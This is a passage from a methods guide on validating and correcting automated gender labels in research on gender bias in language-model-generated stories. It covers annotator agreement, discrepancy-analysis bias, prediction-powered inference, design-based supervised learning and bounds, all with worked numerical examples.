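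*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) describes this as a paradox that arises when nearly all cases fall into one category. For a study of gender, though, the low kappa is a useful warning, because the annotators agreed on only two of the eight characters that at least one of them called female. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2025) advises calculating kappa for each category, which would show the poor agreement on female labels. A stratified sample with as many female labels as male ones also tends to give a higher kappa than a random sample from the same texts, so kappas from different studies are hard to compare.

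Measured agreement also depends on who the annotators are. When five people labelled the same 600 items for *MIRROR*, kappa ranged from 0.77 to 0.92 depending on the pair compared. A study with two annotators reports the kappa for only one pair, and another pair might have given a different value.

High agreement shows that different people apply the rule in the same way, but not that their labels are correct. If two readers both assume nurses are women, they will give the same label to every nurse whose gender the story doesn't state, and their agreement will raise kappa.

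Careful readers can also disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models and three human coders. The coders were often divided on the same cases, so the paper argues that a disagreement between a model and a person isn't automatically the model's error, and that validation should test whether the text and the coding rule produce a stable answer at all. In a gender study, the proportion of disputed texts indicates how small a gap is worth interpreting. If readers dispute 6% of the stories, a two-point gap between models may depend on how the third reader settles those disputes.

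### Second labellers and disputed texts

Running a second labeller over the whole collection takes little effort. The texts on which the two labellers disagree are a good place to look for faults, because reading them turns up many errors per hour. In Che and colleagues' data, reading such texts showed that the pronoun rule was counting pronouns that referred to other characters.

Checking only the stories on which two labellers disagree can't show how often either labeller is wrong overall, because it misses the mistakes that both make. Suppose the first labeller mislabels 50 of 1,000 stories and the second makes the same mistake on 20 of those 50. People who read only the disputed stories will find 30 of the first labeller's errors and conclude that its error rate is 3%, when it is 5%.

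Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one. In discrepancy analysis, they run a third test only on the patients for whom the two results conflict. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review, reports that this is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a study of a test for respiratory infections in which the third test matched the new one in 55 of 86 conflicts. Because of this risk of bias, the researchers didn't use the third test to reclassify any results.

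The Stack Overflow study shows how such a recheck can inflate a labeller's score. Crowd workers accepted 26 of the tool's 44 female labels, a predictive value of 59%. The researchers then rechecked the other 18 and sided with the tool on 9, which raised the value to 80%. They don't report rechecking the labels that the workers had accepted, and a recheck limited to rejected labels can raise the score but not lower it.

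Disputed texts can still improve a random sample if researchers treat them as a separate stratum. With 70 disputed stories in every 1,000, as in Che and colleagues' data, readers might check most of the 70 and a random 200 of the other 930, then weight each group's results by its share of all the stories. They still need to check the agreed stories because a 2% error rate there would mean about 19 wrong labels, as many as the judge would make on the 70 disputed ones.

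### Designs that need no inferred label

Some studies can avoid the labeller altogether, but each way of doing so changes what the study measures.

Stating the gender in the prompt works for comparing how a model writes about each gender, but not for measuring how often it chooses each one. A model may also write differently about a woman when told to than when it chooses to itself. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, stories with a stated gender were less fluent, by 0.55 points on a five-point scale for LLaDA and 0.20 for Dream. They also contained more general description of the character ("good", "loved", "married") and more daily routine ("wakes", "breakfast"). LLaDA and Dream are small models of an unusual type, so the loss of fluency may not occur in stronger models.

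Those models fill in blanks, so the researchers could also place "she" or "he" in the empty text before the model wrote anything else. The protagonist had the chosen gender in 98% or 99% of the stories, fluency went up, and remarks about the character's gender stayed rare. This method comes closer to the model's ordinary writing, but someone who can only send prompts to a chatbot can't use it.

*Once Upon a Bias* varies the gender of the child who will hear the story. The researchers crossed daughters and sons with 16 models, 35 countries and 12 narrators, such as a grandmother or an older brother, and kept 62,873 stories. Words about agency (acting and achieving) were 8.5% more frequent in the stories for sons than in those for daughters, and words about communion (warmth and relationships) were 6.7% less frequent. Errors in gender labels can't explain these differences, because the researchers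 assigned each child's gender themselves.

The stories are still grouped by listener, though, and the researchers counted words about all the characters in a story. Stories for sons might contain more agency words because more of their heroes are boys, or because the model gives heroes of any gender more to do when the listener is a son. Distinguishing between these explanations would require labelling each hero's gender.

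The outcome measure still needs to be checked with this design. When three reviewers compared 50 matched pairs of stories, their ratings of communion tracked the word counts fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match). For agency, the correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The model can also record the character's gender in a separate field alongside the story. If the field comes after the story, the model is labelling its own text, and its labels need the same validation as any other judge's. If the field comes first, the model has to decide the gender before writing, which may eliminate stories that would have left it open. *Tag-first*, a 2025 method by Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues that Che and colleagues cite, similarly draws a person's attributes before generating the text.

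The share of women can depend on when the model settles the gender. Che and colleagues tested LLaDA on prompts for which its own probabilities were close to even. When the model filled in four tokens at a time in its default way, 80% of the protagonists were men. When the researchers fixed the pronoun first, 51% or 52% were. Ordinary chatbots write from left to right, so the effect may be smaller or absent in them. A researcher can test this by running the prompt with and without the field and having people label a sample of each set of outputs.

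### Principles for labels based on names

Lockhart and colleagues recommend five principles for using name-based inference responsibly. *What's in a Name?*, a short account of their study, describes three of them, all of which have consequences for generated text.

One option is to reject a labelling method where its use isn't justified. For example, pronouns in a story are better evidence of a character's gender than the character's name. Gautam and colleagues likewise end their guidance by asking whether the work is still worth doing once its harms and errors are clear.

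Another is to fit the inference to the population under study, with help from people who know that population. For generated stories, the population is the characters a particular model writes, not the people in a birth register.

Lockhart and colleagues also consider name-based estimates better suited to totals than to individuals. A share measurement uses a total, but a group comparison uses each label to assign a text to a group, so it depends on the individual classifications they trust less.

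Researchers should also report the settings they chose. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (2026), which compares three tools on the names of real people, calls it essential to report the population, the tool's settings, the confidence threshold and how unclassified names were handled. In that comparison, a stricter threshold left so many names unlabelled that the overall error rate went up.

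### What to report

- The definition of each category, what counts as evidence of gender, and how annotators identified the protagonist.
- The labeller and its version, with the full instructions or word list. For a name tool, also the source of its names, the country setting and the threshold.
- The percentage of texts without a label, for each model and prompt group.
- How the researchers drew the validation sample, with the size and weight of each stratum.
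- The number of annotators, what they could see, their agreement for each category, and how many disputes a third person settled.
- A confusion matrix in counts for each condition and, in a group comparison, for each level of the outcome, with confidence intervals for the error rates.
- The main result recalculated with a second labeller.
- The annotators' original answers, including those that the third person overruled.

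## Can a measured gap be corrected for label errors?

Researchers can correct a measured gap if people have labelled a random sample of the same texts. The correction removes the bias caused by label errors but widens the confidence interval, and a correction based on the wrong error rates can make a false gap larger. Few researchers make this correction. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies published between 2013 and 2021 that used automated text classifiers, and found only one that corrected its results for classification errors.

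### Correcting a share

The oldest method solves the formula for the measured share backwards. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an earlier example, a model wrote about women in half of its stories, but a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 measured 42.5%. The formula gives 0.375 / 0.75, or 50%, which is correct.

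Dividing by 0.75 also multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 / 0.75², or about 1.8, even if the researchers know the error rates exactly. With 1,000 stories, the 95% margin of error rises from 3.1 points to 4.1.

In practice the error rates are estimates too. If readers have checked 100 women and 100 men, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a margin of error of 7.2 points. Using only readers' labels for 200 random stories would give a margin of 6.9 points, so the correction has no advantage here. Generating more stories helps only a little, because the margin cannot fall below 6.0 points unless readers also check more stories.

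Lee and colleagues worked out when this correction is more precise than using hand labels alone. The table applies their result to labellers that are equally accurate for women and men, assuming a large hand-labelled sample and an unlimited supply of automated labels.

| Sensitivity and specificity | True shares for which the correction is more precise |
| --- | --- |
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
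| 98.5% | 2% to 98% |

The formula can also return impossible values. If the same labeller had measured a share of 3%, the corrected share would be −2.7%. This can happen by chance, but it can also mean that the error rates come from texts unlike the ones under study.

Researchers have begun to use the method with current language models as judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then used these error rates to correct the share of similar pairs among 65,704. It calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole papers and drawing new error rates each time, so the intervals reflect uncertainty about both the sample of papers and the error rates.

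A correction based on three mistakes in 94 pairs is unreliable when few pairs are similar. If GPT-5.4 had called 10% of a set of pairs similar, the corrected share would be about 8%, but with two more mistakes on the 94 pairs, the corrected share would be 6%. The researchers also had to assume that GPT-5.4's error rates were the same for all 65,704 pairs.

### Three or more categories

With three categories, the researchers need to know how often each true category receives each label. Suppose a language model labels characters female, male or unstated, and often guesses when the text leaves the gender open:

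| Textual gender | Labelled female | Labelled male | Labelled unstated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Man | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Unstated | 30% | 10% | 60% |

In a new collection, the labeller marks 35.5% of the characters as female, 48.5% as male and 16% as unstated. Each measured share is a sum of contributions from the three true groups, which gives three equations whose three unknowns are the true shares. Solving them is called inverting the confusion matrix.

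The "unstated" column is the easiest place to start. If u is the true share of unstated characters, the label should appear on 60% of them and on 5% of everyone else:

0.16 = 0.60 × u + 0.05 × (1 − u)

This gives u = 0.20, so women and men together make up 80%. Putting that into the equation for the female label gives 30% women, which leaves 50% men. The raw labels overstated the share of women by 5.5 points.

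The solution becomes unstable when the labeller gives two categories nearly the same mix of labels, and if their rows were identical, no amount of data could separate them. With the rates in the table above, an error of one point in the measured share changes u by 1.8 points. If the labeller used "unstated" for only 10% of the unstated characters, close to the 5% for everyone else, the same error would change u by 20 points.

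Lee and colleagues simulated the method with six categories, 1,000 items and 200 hand labels. The simulated judge assigned an average of 312 items to a category that truly had 250. The correction reduced this average to 265 but increased its standard error from 2.4 to 11.8 items.

Rare categories are the hardest to correct, because their error rates are estimated from only a handful of texts. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories, which works for neighbouring points on a rating scale. But merging non-binary characters with another group would remove the group the study set out to count, so it's better to read more texts that are likely to contain such characters.

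### Correcting a group comparison

Label errors that are unrelated to the outcome multiply a difference between women and men by a known factor, so dividing by it restores the difference:

true difference = measured difference / (predictive value of "female" + predictive value of "male" − 1)

For the 1,000 stories about managers, the measured difference in attention to appearance was 8 points and the factor was 0.665. Dividing 8 by 0.665 gives the true difference of 12 points. The predictive values must come from the same collection of stories, because they change with the share of women in it.

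The formula doesn't work if the errors are outcome-dependent. In the example where the labeller mislabelled a fifth of the female leaders, the measured leadership gap was −10.1 points, but the true gap was zero. Dividing by the factor of 0.91 gives −11.1, which is even further from the truth.

### Combining hand labels with automated ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far off the labels are in a hand-labelled sample and subtracts that error from the result for the whole collection:

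corrected share = automated share in the unread texts − (automated share in the sample − human share in the sample)

Suppose a labeller marks 42.5% of 10,000 stories as being about women. Readers then label 400 other stories, drawn at random from the same collection, and find that 204 of them, or 51%, are about women. The labeller missed 40 of these and marked 8 stories about men as being about women, so it counted 172, or 43%. Its share is 8 points too low in the sample, so the corrected share for the 10,000 stories is 42.5 + 8, or 50.5%.

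A refined version, PPI++, gives the automated labels less weight when they are less informative. It starts from the human share in the sample and adjusts it:

corrected share = human share in the sample + weight × (automated share in the unread texts − automated share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 gives the hand labels alone. A weight of about 0.75 minimises the variance here. The table compares the results for the same data.

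| Method | Share of women | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated labels alone | 42.5% | ±1.0 points |
| 400 hand labels alone | 51.0% | ±4.9 |
| Correction by error rates | 50.3% | ±4.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50.5% | ±3.4 |
| PPI++ | 50.6% | ±3.2 |

Using the automated labels alone gives the smallest margin of error, but the estimate itself is wrong. Prediction-powered inference is more precise than the older correction by error rates, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this always holds in large samples. One reason is that the older method uses the readers' labels only to estimate error rates and ignores the share of women the readers found.

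The benefit depends heavily on the labeller's accuracy. In this example, 400 hand labels and 10,000 automated ones give about the same precision as 800 hand labels alone. If the labeller were right about 98.5% of women and 98.5% of men, the margin would be ±1.5 points, which would take about 4,000 hand labels to match without the automated ones.

### Why the hand labels must be a random sample

The subtraction works only if the labels are wrong by the same amount, on average, in the sample and in the unread texts. Suppose researchers take a correction from a collection in which half of the characters were women and apply it to one in which 20% are. A labeller with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would measure 20% in the second collection, because its two kinds of error cancel out. Adding the old correction of 7.5 points would produce 27.5%.

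Lee and colleagues show that the correction by error rates avoids this problem, and it would give 20% here. But it assumes that the error rates are the same in both collections, which is doubtful if the two sets of stories differ in length or number of characters. A random sample from the collection under study makes both assumptions unnecessary.

The sample doesn't have to give every text the same chance of selection. Design-based supervised learning, a method by Egami and colleagues, uses the known probability that readers would receive each text. With 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, every text that readers checked gets an adjusted value:

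adjusted value = automated label + (hand label − automated label) / probability of selection

Unread texts keep their automated label. In the stratified sample described earlier, readers checked 200 of 2,600 stories labelled female and 200 of 7,400 labelled male, so the probabilities were 1/13 and 1/37. A man labelled female has an adjusted value of −12, and a woman labelled male has a value of 37. These numbers mean nothing for a single story, but their average is the corrected share. The readers found 62 such men and 5 such women:

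(2,600 − 62 × 13 + 5 × 37) / 10,000 = 19.8%

Someone who ignored the selection probabilities would count 200 female labels but 143 women among the 400 stories, a difference of 14 percentage points. They would subtract that from the measured 26% and report 12%. Every story needs some chance of selection, so sampling only disputed stories won't work.

According to the lecture slides *LLMs for Social Science*, design-based supervised learning also works for group comparisons, where the predicted label, gender, is an explanatory variable. It still works when label errors depend on the outcome, because the readers' sample contains those errors in their true proportion.

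In the example with female leaders, the labels put 200 leaders among 450 women and 300 among 550 men. If readers check a random tenth of the 1,000 stories, they should find about five female leaders labelled male. Each represents ten stories, so the researchers move 50 leaders from the male group to the female group. Half of each group are then leaders, and the false gap disappears. The researchers don't need to know why the labeller made those mistakes, but with so few in the sample, chance can throw the correction off. If the readers happened to find only two, a gap of 6 points would remain.

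### Comparing two models

Researchers comparing two models may check the labeller on only one model's texts and use those error rates for both. The correction then divides the measured gap between the models by a single number below 1, which enlarges the gap but cannot reverse its direction.

In the earlier example, two models write about women equally often, but the labeler's sensitivity is 0.95 on the first model's text and 0.80 on the second's, which creates a false gap of 7.5 points. Correcting both shares with the labeler's error rates on the first model's text widens the gap to 8.3 points, while correcting each share with the rates for that model's own text removes it.

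Fiedler tested this on the comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, where judges' errors had reversed the models' order on biology questions. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Biology (true lead 4.8) | Maths (true lead 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's labels alone | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
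| Shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++ | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

Correcting with shared error rates was worse than not correcting at all. In biology, researchers would have had a warning, because the judge was clearly less accurate on Gemma's answers. In maths, the difference in its accuracy on the two models could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still gave a result in the wrong direction with high confidence. A non-significant difference in error rates therefore doesn't justify using the same rates for both models.

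PPI++ did best but overstated Gemma's lead in biology. This may be because the judge was so poor that PPI++ relied mostly on the human-labelled answers, which happened to favour Gemma. Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim in such cases instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

Gender labellers are usually much more accurate than this judge, so corrections should work better for them. Suppose readers check 400 stories from each of two models, and the labeller labels 10,000 from each. With a labeller like the one in the worked example, prediction-powered inference measures the difference between the models to within 4.9 points. With one that labels 98.5% of characters correctly, the margin is 2.2 points, small enough to detect a gap of 3 points.

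### Modelling the errors

TeBlunthuis and colleagues developed a correction for more complicated analyses, such as a regression with several explanatory variables. For a group comparison, it fits three connected models at once:

- how the outcome depends on gender
- how common each gender is
- how the automated label depends on gender, the outcome and any other relevant variable

The hand-labelled texts show how the character's gender, the automated label and the outcome are related. For each text without a hand label, the method weights the possibilities that the character is a woman or a man by how well each fits the label and the outcome. It then finds the parameter values that make all the data most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood.

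The researchers tested it in simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 texts, 100 to 400 hand labels and classifiers that were only 72% to 74% accurate. The classifier measured either a grouping variable or the outcome, and its errors were either random or systematic. The uncorrected labels gave biased results in all four situations. When the errors in a grouping variable depended on the outcome, the estimated effect had the wrong sign.

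The likelihood method gave the right answer on average in all four. Multiple imputation, which fills in the missing hand labels many times and pools the results, also corrected for errors in the grouping variable that depended on the outcome, but less precisely. A calibration method by Fong and Tyler worked only when errors in that variable were random. A method using summary error rates was biased in all four, though less so when readers had labelled more of the texts.

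These simulations somewhat favour the likelihood method, since its model of the errors matched how the researchers had generated them. If a labeller misses women mainly in long stories and the error model leaves out length, the correction can fail. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning rely on the sampling procedure, which researchers control, and don't need a correct model of the errors.

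Hand labels alone also gave the right answer on average in all four situations, but with less precision. All of these methods treat the readers' labels as correct. If readers assume that a nurse of unstated gender is a woman, the correction moves the estimate towards their assumption.

### Bounds when hand labels are scarce

Sometimes researchers have a probability of each gender for every character but too few hand labels to correct the measured gap. Elzayn, Black and colleagues showed in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) that the true difference can lie between two simple estimates. They developed the method for data in which people's race is mostly unknown.

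Suppose that in a collection of stories, half the characters have names that belong to women 80% of the time, and the other half have names that belong to women 20% of the time. The table shows how many characters the stories describe by their looks.

| Names | Women | Men | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% women | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| 20% women | 50% | 30% | 34% |

Overall, this is 58% of the women and 32% of the men, so the true difference is 26 points. Researchers without gender labels see only the last column. They can make two estimates from it:

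- Weighting every character by the probability of each gender gives 51.6% for women and 38.4% for men, a difference of 13 points.
- The figure rises by 22 points as the share of women rises by 60. Extending that line from names with no women to names with only women gives a difference of 37 points.

The true difference lies between the two estimates because two conditions hold. Among characters with the same kind of name, the stories describe women by their looks more often than they do men. Among characters of the same gender, they do this more often for those with more feminine names. If both relationships were reversed, the lower estimate would become the higher one. If only one were reversed, both estimates would be too high or both too low.

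A small hand-labelled sample can show which case applies, because it only has to establish the direction of each relationship. In tests on voter data, the bounds were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods. The bounds also depend on accurate gender probabilities for the characters in the stories, which a register of births doesn't provide.

*De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) presents another method, developed for imputed race in health care. Researchers choose a plausible range for the average error in the group probabilities, separately for cases with and without the outcome, and report the lowest and highest corrected results. The method also works with plain labels instead of probabilities.

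In the example with 500 leaders and 500 others, the labels put women at 40% of the leaders and 50% of the others. If each figure could be wrong by up to 10 points, women's share of the leaders could be anywhere from 30 points below their share of the others to 10 points above it. The result depends on the chosen error range, so researchers need to justify that range, ideally with whatever hand labels they have.

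### A joint model of names and outcomes

In Pipal and colleagues' study of North Carolina voters, the main versions of a method called BIRDiE estimated the gap in Democratic registration between White and Black voters to within 3 points, without using anyone's reported race. BIRDiE models the outcome and race together, so a person's party registration helps to estimate their race. The true gap was −52.9 points, and the estimates were −55.8 using surnames, −54.1 with county added and −54.9 with census tract.

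The surname result improves on hard labels based on the same surnames, which missed the gap by 33 points, and on probability weights, which missed it by 43. BIRDiE assumes that party doesn't depend on surname among people of the same race in the same area. If that holds, comparing surnames that are more and less common among Black voters reveals the difference between the groups. The second estimate in the example of names and looks relies on the same assumption, but it came out too high because the names there were related to the outcome.

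With surnames alone, a version that estimated separate patterns for each county understated the gap by 9 to 12 points. Half of the counties had fewer than 79 voters in the sample, too few to separate the groups when surnames gave such vague probabilities. BIRDiE also didn't correct the count of Black voters. With surnames alone, it put their share of the sample almost 10 points below the true 25%.

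Pipal and colleagues know of no validated equivalent for gender. In generated stories, the assumption would mean that a model writes about a woman called Robin exactly as it writes about a woman called Emma in a comparable story. Researchers studying bias can't assume this, because the model chooses the name and the description together. They can test it with hand-labelled stories by comparing characters of the same gender with different names.

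### Choosing a method

1. Start with the hand labels alone, as TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise. If they answer the question with enough precision, stop there.
2. If the interval is too wide and readers have labelled a random sample from every model or group in the comparison, combine those labels with the automated ones through PPI++ or design-based supervised learning. Publish the uncorrected result as well.
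3. If the only hand labels come from other texts, correct a share by its error rates only when the labeller gets well over 85% of both women and men right and there is a good reason to expect the same rates in the new texts. Repeat the calculation with other plausible rates, and don't correct a group comparison this way.
4. If there are too few hand labels for a correction, report bounds. When they include zero, the study hasn't established which gender or which model is ahead.
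5. If the labeller does little better than chance for any of the groups, set its labels aside and have people label more texts.
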